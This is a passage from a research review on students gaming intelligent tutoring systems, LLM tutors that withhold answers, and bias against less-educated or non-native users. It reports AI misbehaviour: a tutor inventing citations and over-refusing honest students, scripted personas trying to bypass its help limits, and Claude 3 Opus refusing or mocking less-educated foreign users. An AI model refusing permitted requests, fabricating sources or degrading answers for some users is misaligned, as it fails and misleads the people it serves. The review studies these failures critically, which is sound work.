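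Some of the extra talk was presumably students reading hints aloud, since clips with many hint requests contain more to read. Ten volunteers who have to keep talking also differ from a class of thirteen-year-olds. Even so, these students were clearly making an effort. They seem to have put it into reacting to the tutor's feedback rather than working out a plan, so a detector designed to catch idleness would miss them.

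### How detectors learn to recognise gaming

A detector needs examples that people have labelled. Observers can label behaviour during a lesson, as in the scatterplot study, or coders can label the logs afterwards. Two coders in the chemistry study agreed closely on which clips involved gaming (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, trained a detector on classroom observations. They described each action in the log by 26 basic features, including how long it took, which part of the screen the student used, and how many errors the student had made on the same skill in earlier problems. A program then searched for the combination of features that best predicted gaming. It estimated which of each student's actions were gaming and compared the total with how often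 the observers had seen that student game, so nobody had to label thousands of individual clicks.

In the scatterplot lesson, the most useful signs included several quick actions in a row and a high error rate on skills that involved choosing from a menu. In a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids, they included very brief help requests in quick succession, and repeated requests on skills the student had often got wrong.

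Some students gamed without any apparent harm to their learning, so Baker and colleagues trained the detector to find only students who gamed and learned poorly. Given one such student and one who never gamed, it identified the harmful gamer 85% of the time. When the other student was a harmless gamer, it did so 96% of the time. But "harmful" depends on how much the student learned, and the detector's features include past errors, so it may partly have learned to recognise students who were struggling for any reason.

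The detector worked fairly well on new students in the same lesson. Trained on students from 2003 and tested on students from 2004, it scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and the reverse gave 0.77. Detectors did much worse on a different lesson. One trained on scatterplots scored 0.55 on geometry, and one trained on geometry scored 0.53 on scatterplots. Both lessons came from the same curriculum, and the observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed them, so each detector had apparently learned the details of one lesson's screen.

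A chat window looks the same for every subject, but a conversation has no close equivalent to the time a student takes to choose from a menu. A detector for chat would therefore need new examples and probably different features.

### Expert rules and the 2022 correction

An alternative is to ask experts how they recognise gaming and write down their rules. One such detector has 13 patterns. In one, a student enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong answer in the same place, then another similar answer. The detector measures similarity by how many characters must change to turn one answer into the other. If a sequence of actions matches any pattern, the detector flags every action in the sequence. In earlier comparisons, these rules matched experts' labels on new tutors better than a learned model did.

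In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues applied the rules to 98,176 actions by 129 students in an algebra tutor. The rules flagged 18% of actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier work. The students they flagged most often had learned no less than the others.

Huang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the format of the tasks. Students were flagged far more often when they chose answers from a menu than when they typed them or filled in a table. One version of the course put the menu tasks in later units, which stronger students reached sooner. Those students therefore did a larger share of menu tasks and seemed to game the system more, even if they behaved the same as everyone else on the same task.

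Their 2022 model corrects for this in the way that an exam board allows for hard questions. It treats the chance that the rules will flag an action as depending on both the student and the circumstances:

log odds of a flag = student's gaming tendency + task format + earlier test score + practice so far

The full version also lets the effects of the test score and practice differ between formats. Suppose one student works mostly with menus and another mostly with typed answers, and the rules flag 20% of each student's actions. The second student gets a higher gaming tendency, because flags are rarer on typed answers.

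The table shows how strongly each measure was related to learning in three groups of students. A negative number means that students who gamed more learned less.

| Students | Rules alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 129 in autumn 2019 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| 222 in spring 2020 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| 99 in autumn 2021 | −0.29 | −0.36 |

The researchers developed the correction by looking for a link with learning in the 2019 data, so the later groups are the fairer test, and the correction helped there too. A correlation of −0.20 is still weak and accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much students learned. That may be enough to compare two versions of a course, but it is far too little to judge an individual student.

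An assistant would need a similar correction. People probably request complete answers more often for tax forms than for chess openings, so an uncorrected detector would wrongly count a difference between tasks as a difference between people.

### When clicking through is sensible

In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, Shih, Koedinger and Scheines challenge the idea of hint abuse. They argue that a student who clicks quickly to the last hint may be looking for a worked example, and that the tutor often provides no easier way to get one. If so, the important measure should be how long the student thinks about the answer after reaching it.

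The log doesn't record thinking, so Shih and colleagues estimated thinking time from two measures. The first is the time between seeing the last hint and entering the answer, minus typing time, which they estimated from each student's fastest entry, usually about a second. The second is any extra time the student spends on the next step, compared with their usual time on steps that follow one they solved without the last hint. The researchers treat this extra time as reflection on the hint. They used each student's median so that a few long interruptions wouldn't distort the result.

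For example, suppose a student typically enters the answer 8 seconds after the last hint and needs 1 second to type it, which leaves 7 seconds of thinking. If the next step then takes 12 seconds instead of the student's usual 9, the student probably spent another 3 seconds reflecting. The total is 10 seconds of thinking, however fast the student clicked through the earlier hints.

Shih and colleagues tested this on data from the geometry tutor. Among 18 students who only had to give answers, those who spent longer thinking about the last hint tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.41 among 19 others who also had to name the theorem behind each answer. In the first group, total time in the tutor had a correlation of only 0.23 with learning. With so few students, these correlations are very uncertain, and the 0.41 would miss the usual significance cutoff in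 a two-sided test. Diligence may also explain part of the pattern, if diligent students read more slowly and learn more for other reasons.

Given this argument, though, some of the behaviour recorded as abuse in the geometry logs is probably what teachers encourage when they hand out a worked example. The 68% describes what students did with the hints before the last one, and LearnLab notes that students who click through typically study the last hint for a while before using it.

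The measure gives one number for each student over many hints, so it can't show whether a particular click was a mistake. A detector needs that information to interrupt someone at the right moment.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose gaming occurs in 3% of moments, as in the scatterplot classes, and a detector catches 80% of it while wrongly flagging 5% of everything else. Of 1,000 moments, 30 involve gaming. The detector flags 24 of those and about 48 of the other 970, so only one in three of its flags is correct.

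The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common gaming is. Zhang and colleagues give typical rates of 3% to 10% in many studies, and 20% to 40% in tutors with many hints and small steps. With the same detector, 64% of flags would be correct if the rate were 10%, and 91% if it were 40%. A company that tests its detector in a course with a lot of gaming could therefore overestimate how often the flags will be correct in courses with less.

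Waiting for a second flag helps if the errors are independent. In the first example, a second flag would raise the chance that the student is gaming from 33% to about 89%. But errors often aren't independent. A very fast reader will keep triggering a rule about response times, so later flags add almost no evidence of gaming.

### Answer-seeking in 500 conversations

Kobler and colleagues at the University of Sydney tried to measure similar behaviour in chat. They analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations between students and AI systems. Four hundred of the conversations came from optional teaching tools that gave guiding questions and hints in biochemistry, medical science and data science courses. The other hundred came from a computer science course that let students use an assistant freely for all their work.

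One of their measures is a resistance score. A language model finds each point where the AI offered a hint or a leading question, then judges whether the student engaged with it, ignored it or demanded the answer. The score is

(demands for the answer + 0.5 × hints ignored) ÷ all hints and leading questions

An ignored hint counts as half a point and a demand for the answer counts as one, and the total is divided by the number of hints received. A student who receives eight hints, uses five, ignores two and once demands the answer therefore scores (1 + 1) ÷ 8 = 0.25. The researchers based these weights on their teaching experience. Nobody has shown that ignoring a hint does half as much harm as demanding the answer.

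When GPT-5 scored one exchange at a time, its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings and matched them exactly on a five-point scale 63% of the time. Two human raters matched each other exactly 60% of the time. When GPT-5 scored whole conversations, the correlation fell to 0.49, perhaps because it is hard to give a single score to a student who tries hard for ten minutes and then gives up. Both raters were members of the research team, so the agreement shows only that a model can apply the team's idea of resistance about as consistently as they can.

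The average resistance score was almost the same for the teaching tools (0.227) and the unrestricted assistant (0.223). By this score, students demanded the answer after at most 23% of hints. The paper also reports that students ignored guidance in 49% of cases and directly requested answers in 18.3%. These can't be shares of all hints, because together they would give a score above 0.4. The score is therefore safer to rely on, and it gives little support to the paper's claim that students systematically avoided guidance.

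Resistance scores differed most between two tools that the same biochemistry students used one after the other. The first asked questions but gave the answer when a student pressed for it, and it scored 0.156. The second, which was supposed to give only guiding questions until the student showed understanding, scored 0.326. Kobler and colleagues acknowledge that end-of-term pressure may explain some of the increase. But a tool that refuses to answer also gives students more to resist, much as useless early hints from a tutor encourage them to click through.

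A separate measure classified conversations by whether students were exploring ideas or seeking answers. Students mostly sought answers in 66.5% of conversations with the teaching tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant. Kobler and colleagues conclude that how a course deploys a tool matters more than students' preferences. That's plausible, but the courses also differed in subject, year and type of assignment, and the study didn't measure what anyone learned. One tool, a quiz on past exam questions, scored very low for exploration even though students were using it as intended.

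An automated measure of dependence on assignments flagged 72% of conversations with the same quiz tool, but human raters found substantial dependence in only 7%. Even if the measure caught all of those, at least nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. Past exam questions look like homework, and the measure didn't distinguish practice from copying. Across all the courses, the human raters found no dependence on assignments in 81% of conversations, which seems at odds with the paper's claim that students often paste in assignment questions to get solutions.

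Chat logs also reveal only excessive use of help, not too little. A tutoring system records a student who gets a step wrong six times and never asks for a hint, but an assistant has no record of someone who struggles alone and never opens it.

### What a flag can mean outside a lesson

Most people who use a general assistant never agreed to be taught. Someone who asks for a translated email, ignores the grammar notes and then asks for a shorter version would score high on resistance despite doing nothing wrong. A detector that treated such requests as gaming would have a false alarm rate far above the 5% in the earlier example.

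Flagging that a user is using help to avoid thinking makes sense only within a part of the conversation that the user has set up as practice. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to quiz her on Spanish past tenses because she has an exam on Friday. She answers nine of the first ten questions with "no idea, tell me" within a few seconds. That is reasonable evidence that the quiz isn't working as she intended. If she then asks the assistant to write a complaint in Spanish to a hotel in Madrid, that request isn't evidence about her study habits.

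Even during the quiz, she may be using the answers as worked examples. An assistant can't easily apply Shih and colleagues' timings, because she might spend a two-minute gap between messages studying carefully or talking on the phone. But it can check whether she gets the next verb of the same type right without help, which is better evidence. If she does, the answers are probably teaching her something, but they probably aren't if she asks for the tenth answer exactly as she asked for the first.

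The wording of the flag also matters. A student could check and dispute "asked for the answer before trying on nine of ten practice questions," but "avoids effort" is a guess about her motives. People also click through hints because they are anxious, in a hurry, stuck, or looking for an example.

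## Responding to answer extraction

When a tutoring system detects signs that a student is using its help to avoid thinking, it can delay the help, comment on the behavior, require extra work in exchange for the help or block it. Researchers have tried all four, and most changed how students used help without clearly changing what they learned.

### Making hints slower

Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, tested a mild deterrent on 60 students learning calculus with a tutor. For 27 students, the tutor waited ten seconds before answering any request for help. These students were also warned about the delay and asked not to request help unless they really needed it. The other 33 got hints immediately and were told nothing about when to ask.

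Students with the delay averaged 7.4 requests and the others averaged 22.8, but both groups learned about the same amount. Among the 28 students with the lowest starting scores, those with the delay gained 4.9 points on a 28-point test and the others gained 1.8. With 14 students in each subgroup, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wait from that of being asked to hold back.

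Students could ask for help less often because this tutor also gave it unprompted, at random, about half the times they selected a step or made an error. A few discovered that they could select a step, cancel and select it again until help appeared. Murray and VanLehn saw this only a few times, but any rule about when help appears gives students something new to exploit. Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, call this an "arms race".

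A similar measure is a minimum working time, in which the tutor accepts no answer or help request until the student has spent a set time on the step. Students can wait it out, and it delays those who already know what to do. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe the second problem in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems*. Their first set of rules for good help-seeking required students always to take their time before attempting a step. In the logs, quick attempts on skills a student already had were associated with large learning gains, so the researchers dropped the requirement for those steps. Setting a sensible minimum time therefore requires a decent estimate of the person's competence. A general assistant usually lacks one, and its users would probably mistake a ten-second pause for a slow server.

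### Commenting on how students ask

The Help Tutor gives students feedback on how they use hints, without changing the hints themselves. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues added it to the geometry Cognitive Tutor. It compares each action with a set of help-seeking rules and displays a message when the student breaks one. A student who rushes may read that "hurrying through these steps may lead to later errors", and one who keeps failing may be advised to ask for a hint. In the first experiment, the rules flagged 17% of actions, whereas the 2004 version had classed 72% as unproductive. Students with more flagged actions tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.42).

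*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports two classroom experiments, with 58 and 67 students. The second added a short lesson on asking for help and exercises in judging one's own ability. In both experiments, students with the Help Tutor used hints better than students without it. In the second, the improvement continued after the Help Tutor was switched off. Over the following month, students who had used it spent an average of 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds in the other group.

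None of this improved their geometry test scores, which were practically tied in both experiments. That counts against the idea that bad help-seeking causes poor learning. Perhaps some students rush and learn little because they don't care about geometry, and slowing them down doesn't change that. Or perhaps students read the hints for longer without thinking them through, which the rules can't detect from how long a hint stays on the screen.

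Students also disliked the comments, though they often agreed with them. After the second experiment, they were better at saying what someone should do in a hypothetical dilemma about asking for help, but no better at using optional hints on a paper test. Koedinger and colleagues conclude that many students knew the better strategy and chose not to use it.

Less intrusive feedback has had some success. Walonoski and Heffernan displayed a record of each student's behaviour on the student's screen, where the teacher could see it too. Gaming fell and stayed lower in later units without the display, but the researchers did not measure learning. Another team's ProgressTips gave advice between problems instead of interrupting them. Students kept gaming in other ways, but they learned more and liked the tutor better.

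### Scooter the Tutor

In work published in 2006, researchers at Carnegie Mellon added a cartoon puppy called Scooter to the scatterplot lesson. Scooter relies on a detector trained to find harmful gaming. While a student works normally, it looks happy and occasionally says something encouraging. As evidence of gaming builds up, it looks sad and then angry, and advises the student to work carefully. If the student reaches a right answer by gaming, Scooter sets extra exercises on the idea behind the skipped step. These exercises give the student a second chance at the material and mean that gaming no longer saves work.

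The trial ran in five classes at two schools near Pittsburgh. In different weeks, 51 students used the lesson with Scooter and 51 used it without. Observers saw 33% of students gaming without Scooter and 18% with it, a difference just short of the usual significance cutoff (p = 0.07). Students who gamed did so for about as long in both groups, and those with Scooter did not game less after it intervened. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that Scooter's mere presence may have discouraged some students from gaming.

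There was no overall difference in learning. Later papers sometimes credit Scooter with improving learning, mainly because of the third of students who received the most extra exercises. They started behind the rest of the class, learned significantly more than the others and caught up.

That result is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because nobody assigned these students to get more exercises. They got them by gaming on steps they didn't know, so they had more room to improve, and people who score unusually low on one test tend to do better on the next anyway. Students who completed more problems also had more chances to trigger the exercises. Only 39 of the students with Scooter took both tests, so the subgroup contained about 13 people.

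The best reply is that heavy gamers in the group without Scooter also started low, but fell further behind. If low scores tended to rise on their own, theirs should have risen too. However, the researchers defined those heavy gamers differently, as the half of the group with the most harmful gaming. The exercises may well have helped, but this comparison can't establish that they did.

Baker, Corbett and Koedinger illustrate the possible benefit in *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* with two students they call Pat and Chris. Both started out making the mistake of choosing variables that suited a bar graph, and observers saw each of them gaming 10% of the time. Pat, who worked without Scooter, gamed 19 times on steps about choosing variables and still made the same mistake on the final test. Chris gamed 32 times on those steps, received six sets of exercises from Scooter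 and chose the right variables on the final test.

Chris never stopped gaming, so a tutor may not need to eliminate the behaviour if it can teach the skipped material another way. But Chris also completed about six problems to Pat's four, so the exercises were not Chris's only extra practice.

A later replication was less encouraging. *Gaming in Middle Schools* (Belmontes, Fontaine and Genato, 2011), an undergraduate project that Baker supervised, randomly assigned students at a Massachusetts school to work with or without Scooter and ended with data on 139 of them. Average scores rose from 60% to 77% with Scooter and from 68% to 76% without it. The difference in gains could be chance (p = 0.30), and nearly all of it comes from the Scooter group's lower starting score, since the final scores were almost identical. The students who triggered the fewest interventions gained the most, the reverse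 of the pattern in the first trial, although this could also be chance.

Two analyses of Filipino students were no more favourable to Scooter. *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors* (Rodrigo and Beck, 2016) found no effect on how often students got stuck without mastering a skill. *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, 2012) compared 64 students who had Scooter with 62 who did not, and found similar amounts of boredom, confusion and concentration.

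The anger seems to have achieved little. In the Pittsburgh trial, students who saw more of it learned no more than others, and American students who received many interventions liked Scooter least. The exercises are more promising, and false alarms do little damage. As Rodrigo and colleagues point out, a student who already knows the skill can answer quickly and carry on, while one who doesn't probably needs the practice. Withholding help is riskier, because a false alarm leaves an honest student stuck.

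### Restricting help and adding games

In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues analysed a much larger trial, in which 1,976 seventh-grade students in the southeastern United States used one of four algebra programs for nine half-hour sessions. One group worked in ASSISTments with hints and immediate marking. A second did the same problems but got no hints or marking until the end of each problem set. The other two groups used programs with game features. In *DragonBox*, students free a dragon from a box by isolating it, which amounts to solving for x. In *From Here to There!*, they drag symbols to turn one expression into another.

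The researchers wanted to know which program was best for students who tend to game the system, but they could observe gaming only in the group with immediate hints. They therefore estimated how much each of the other students would have gamed, using earlier test scores, attitudes to mathematics and similar information. For delayed help, compared with immediate help, their estimates give

effect on test score = −0.10 + 0.10 × gaming tendency

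The effect is in standard deviations, and an average student has a gaming tendency of 0, so delaying help set the average student back by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The loss disappears at a tendency of 1, which means odds of gaming about 2.7 times the average student's. Only about 5% of students were above that point, so a rule that helped them would have held back most of the class. Even the benefit for that 5% is uncertain, since under the model there is a one-in-ten chance that the delay suited gamers no better than other students.

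The games gave mixed results. *DragonBox* raised scores by about 0.08 standard deviations, and this effect did not clearly depend on how much a student tended to game the system. *From Here to There!* made almost no difference to the average student and probably harmed those who often gamed the system. Vanacore and colleagues suspect that its abstract goals frustrated these students. An earlier trial they cite found that a gamified tutor reduced such gaming and improved learning, so the details of the game probably matter more than whether there is one.

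They suggest withdrawing instant hints only while a student is gaming. In principle, the rest of the class would keep instant hints, but their detector flagged fewer than 5% of the 20-second clips, and when gaming is that rare, most flags can be false alarms. Looking back on this research, Baker accepts that gaming probably has many causes, which is another reason to doubt that one response will suit every student who games.

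### A tutor that withholds the solution

A tutor built on a language model can write out a full solution to almost any course exercise unless its designers prevent it. Their main reason for doing so is a trial in Turkish schools, discussed later, in which an unrestricted chatbot improved students' performance in practice but harmed their later exam results. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a system for two university courses on data structures that ranks help on eight levels and sets a maximum level for each reply.

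| Rung | The most the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| H0 | Respond warmly but add no information |
| H1 | Explain what the exercise is asking for |
| H2 | Say which idea or part of the course materials to look at |
| H3 | Prompt the student's next move with a question |
| H4 | Outline a method in plain language, without any code |
| H5 | Demonstrate how to solve some other exercise |
| H6 | Supply a sketch of the program with gaps at the important lines |
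| H7 | Hand over a complete working program |

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, uses the student's records to limit how much help they can get. The limit is lower for students who have mastered more, so that they have to struggle productively. During an exam, the limit falls almost to zero, and only an instructor can unlock the highest level of help. Once the limit is set, a language model writes the reply, a separate program removes any solution code, and another model checks risky replies before the student sees them.

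The limit comes from records students can't edit, so that they can't argue their way past it. This protection isn't quite complete, because a small model also labels each message, and a message that seems to concern the student's own code raises a low ceiling to H4. Students can therefore get a description of the approach through what they write, but not a solution.

Pisan set four acceptance tests:

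- No complete solution may reach the student.
- The checking model may send back at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and the system may not block any of them outright.
- At least 95% of replies must stay at or below the ceiling when students press for more.
- Nobody may pass an exam by manipulating the tutor or because the grading failed.

The second test matters because a tutor can easily avoid giving answers by being unhelpful. Pisan treats excessive refusal as a failure, arguing that students will leave for an unrestricted chatbot.

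On the first full run, the checking model sent back 43% of the replies to honest students, and only about 77% of replies stayed below the ceiling. As Pisan fixed the obvious failures, subtler ones appeared. Once the tutor had stopped writing code, it named the exact error in plain words. When instructed to base every claim about the course on the course materials, the tutor invented citations if it had found nothing relevant. The policy itself caused some refusals, because it set the ceiling for confident students with broken code too low for any real debugging hint. The final run had no failures on any of the four tests.

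These results show that the tutor can follow its rules, at least on a small script. The students were four scripted personas, one really stuck and three trying to get around the limits, and each run had about two dozen exchanges. A tutor that fails about 12% of the time could still get through 24 exchanges without a failure. Pisan had also used failures on the same kinds of script to fix the system.

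The tests involved no real students, so they provide no evidence about learning. That leaves the most important design choice unsupported. At low rungs, Pisan's rules forbid the tutor from telling a student that a loop needs "less than" where it has "less than or equal to". Withholding the correction may teach the student to find such errors, or it may waste twenty minutes of the student's time on a typo.

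### When students go elsewhere

Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, tested restrictions on AI help with real students in an introductory Python course. They randomly assigned students to one of four versions of an assistant based on GPT-4o, and 132 students remained in the analysis. Each student wrote one short program and repaired two others. None of the versions was supposed to give complete solutions. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and the other two could only ask guiding questions. Within each pair, one version had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other had access only to what the student typed in the chat.

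| Version | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1–5) | Messages per problem | Fully explained the bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, chat only | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Questions, chat only | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Questions, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |

Students gave the lowest rating for help with the tasks to the version that had access to their code but responded only with questions, a significant difference (p = 0.007). One student called this version "super rigid". Students may find another question especially annoying when the assistant plainly has access to the code containing their mistake.

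In that group, 23% of students said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the others. This fits Pisan's worry, but it is weak evidence (p = 0.48), since the 23% is seven of 30 students, only about three more than expected from the rate in the other groups. But Eastwood and colleagues left out students who never used the assigned assistant, so the count misses anyone who went straight to another chatbot. Of the 20 students who said they had used another chatbot, 17 complained that the assigned assistant's guidance was inadequate.

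The differences in understanding could also be due to chance, and they come from one question that students answered immediately after the tasks. Still, if withholding answers improved understanding, students who only got questions should have understood the bug better, and they did not. The experiment can't show whether a full solution would have been worse, because no version offered one.

### Withholding an answer from an adult

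Adults who use a general assistant have usually not agreed to be taught, so the assistant has much less right than a course tutor to withhold an answer for their own good.

The first reason to withhold answers is that people often want two incompatible things. Someone can sincerely want to learn statistics but, at eleven at night, want only the number for question six. Students using the Help Tutor recognised good advice and ignored it. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to learning, since people in the KnowSim study who rated conversations highly tended to learn slightly less. Adults also pay language teachers and driving instructors who don't do everything for them.

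Leaving the choice entirely to users may not work either. In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that students often leave ChatGPT's study mode, which guides them with questions, for the standard one. After interviewing 16 computer science students and six instructors, the researchers recommend restrictions by default, especially when students ask for whole pieces of writing.

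However, someone who pays a driving instructor has asked for lessons, whereas an adult who asks an assistant for an answer has usually decided not to spend their effort on working it out. They also know far more than the assistant about what else they have to do that day. The assistant may also misjudge the situation, since a request that looks like homework may come from someone who isn't studying.

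The evidence of benefit is also too weak to justify overruling users. Delaying hints and commenting on their use produced no overall gain in learning, and withholding help until the end probably harmed the average student. Withholding answers also disadvantages people who rely on one free assistant, since others can get the answer in a minute from a second subscription or a knowledgeable friend. If the assistant hides the restriction by pretending not to know the answer, it is also lying.

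The objections seem decisive against a general assistant refusing a direct request for the user's own good. They are weaker against offering a hint first to someone who has said they are studying, if one plain message is enough to get the answer. But offering hints first to everyone by default would be a nuisance.

The case is harder when the user has asked for the restriction. Suppose the woman practising Spanish past tenses tells the assistant on Monday to make her attempt every verb, even if she complains. On Wednesday she writes, "Just tell me." Holding her to Monday's rule is not ordinary paternalism, because she set the rule. But she may have a good reason to change it, and the assistant can't tell whether she is tired, ill or just tempted. It should remind her once of what she asked for, then give the answer if she repeats the request. She can knowingly choose a stricter rule, as long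 as it applies only to the quiz and not to other tasks, such as her complaint to the hotel.

A university that locks its tutor during an exam is protecting the meaning of the grade for other students and for employers, so the restriction doesn't depend on whether struggling is good for the person taking the exam. Schools also have responsibilities towards children that an assistant doesn't have towards adults.

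The assistant could adapt Scooter's extra exercises to help the woman without refusing her anything. It can tell her the verb and then offer another verb of the same type. If she has learned the pattern, the new one will take her a few seconds. She can ignore it if she has had enough for the evening.

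## Checking that people judged less able get equally good answers

An assistant's estimate of a user's competence can affect the wording, depth and correctness of its answers. Using simpler words and leaving out side issues can help a beginner, but nothing justifies a less correct answer. For example, the maximum safe dose of a painkiller is the same whether or not the reader finished school.

Adjusting an answer's depth to the reader needs more care than adjusting its wording, because leaving something out can make a true answer dangerous. An assistant explaining to a beginner how often to take paracetamol can skip the chemistry, but not the warning that many cold remedies contain the same drug. Omitting a fact that readers need to act safely counts as an error, whatever their level.

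### The 2024 study of less educated users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether language models give worse answers to people who seem less educated. They put a short biography before each multiple-choice question and compared the results with those for the question alone. One biography described Jimmy, who grew up in a small Texas town with little schooling and fixes old cars. Another, written in broken English, described Alexei, from a Russian village. Others described people with doctorates. The test had 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

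On questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. The science results varied more. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model got right in a further test using pairs of biographies that differed only in education.

| | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
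|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus's score was about 25 points lower when the Iranian user had less education. GPT-4's score hardly changed in this comparison, although it fell two or three points with another set of less educated biographies. Llama 3 did badly with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. An irrelevant paragraph before the question seems to have been enough to lower its score, so its fall from 88.7% is poor evidence of prejudice.

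Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. It refused 3.0% of the questions from less educated Americans, so the higher rate came from the combination of little schooling and foreign origin. With no biography, the model correctly answered that nuclear bombs release more of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but it refused to tell the Russian villager and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

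These biographies were close to caricature, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But an assistant with memory may automatically attach a similar description to every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally published the study in March 2026, but it is older than that date suggests. All three models are now several generations old, and the 10.9% figure applies to only one of them.

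### Non-native English

People can also get worse answers because of how they write, before an assistant has estimated anything about them. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (*Native Design Bias*, 2024) collected over 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers who were all trying to get the same results. On tasks with a definite answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. When predicting the rating in a food review, it scored 77% for native speakers and 84% for non-native speakers.

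The researchers then told each model whether the user was a native speaker. With correct labels, all five models did significantly better for native speakers on the tasks with definite answers. With the labels reversed, only two did. The prompts were the same, so some of the gap came from what the researchers told the models about the user.

*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) found a far larger loss. ChatGPT-5.2 got 85.7% of questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but only 69% to 74% when the questions were reworded in the English of Arabic, French, German, Japanese or Mandarin speakers. A drop of 12 points or more is hard to reconcile with the one point that Reusens and colleagues measured on prompts from real people. The smaller figure is probably closer to what most users experience, because rewording an exam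 question can remove the detail on which the answer depends. But the smaller figure comes from older models and easier tasks.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on real writing requests that they had translated from Chinese into English of varying quality. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on features such as vocabulary and spelling. Each step up raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These gains are small, but using a model ten times larger added only about 0.21 points. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because the lowest-scoring requests were deliberately vague and gave the models less information. The replies did not copy users' spelling mistakes but tended to match the vocabulary and organisation of the request, so someone who asks for help because they write poorly may get a poorer letter.

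### Simpler explanations for poorer students

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, January 2026) reports how four models explained mathematics and science to 200 invented students, 100 Indian and 100 American. The students' profiles gave details such as family income, college, disability and, for Indian students, caste and the language of their schooling, but no marks or earlier answers. In one task the model chose among explanations at five levels of difficulty, and in the other it wrote its own. The researchers measured the written explanations with three readability formulas, which convert features such as word and sentence length into a school grade.

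Stated income had a significant effect in both India and the United States for all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all from 2024 or 2025). Effect sizes ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, with the largest occurring when Qwen chose among ready-made explanations for Indian students. Income effects were smaller when models wrote their own explanations. GPT-4o mini wrote at a grade level of 11.1 for rich Indian students and 10.7 for poor ones, and at 11.2 and 10.6 for rich and poor Americans. Few readers would notice a difference of about half a grade. Caste and race made no significant difference in most comparisons, but combining several disadvantages produced the study's headline gap of 2.55 grades, which a student probably would notice.

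An explanation at a lower reading level isn't necessarily worse. In the paper's main example, Qwen explains an electrical circuit to two students. The privileged student gets an explanation at grade 18.7 that reaches the right answer, a phase angle of 60 degrees. The disabled, low-income student gets one at grade 8.4 that uses so much space on definitions that it hits the length limit before finding the angle. The simpler wording did little harm in itself, but that student didn't get the answer because the explanation lost depth.

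The more advanced explanation also contains a mistake. It subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts for the capacitor. In an alternating-current circuit like this, the lamp and capacitor voltages combine like the shorter sides of a right triangle, so the capacitor has about 173 volts. The final angle is right only because the calculation never uses the wrong figure. An audit that measured only reading level would miss the mistake and rate this as the better treatment.

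### Bias in tutoring and feedback

Training a model to teach well doesn't necessarily make it fair. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five language-model tutors teach the same simulated student, changing only what the tutor was told about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. Another model judged, for example, whether the tutor had recognised a mistake or corrected it in a suitable tone. The effect size is 0 if the differences in these judgements favour both groups equally and 1 if they all favour the same group.

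One tutor, TutorRL-7B, was a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in teaching. In physics, the extra training reduced the bias in tone from 0.29 to 0.16 but raised the bias in recognising mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21. The effect of a student's first language grew in all three subjects; in mathematics, it rose from 0.07 to 0.14. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed bias instead of removing it.

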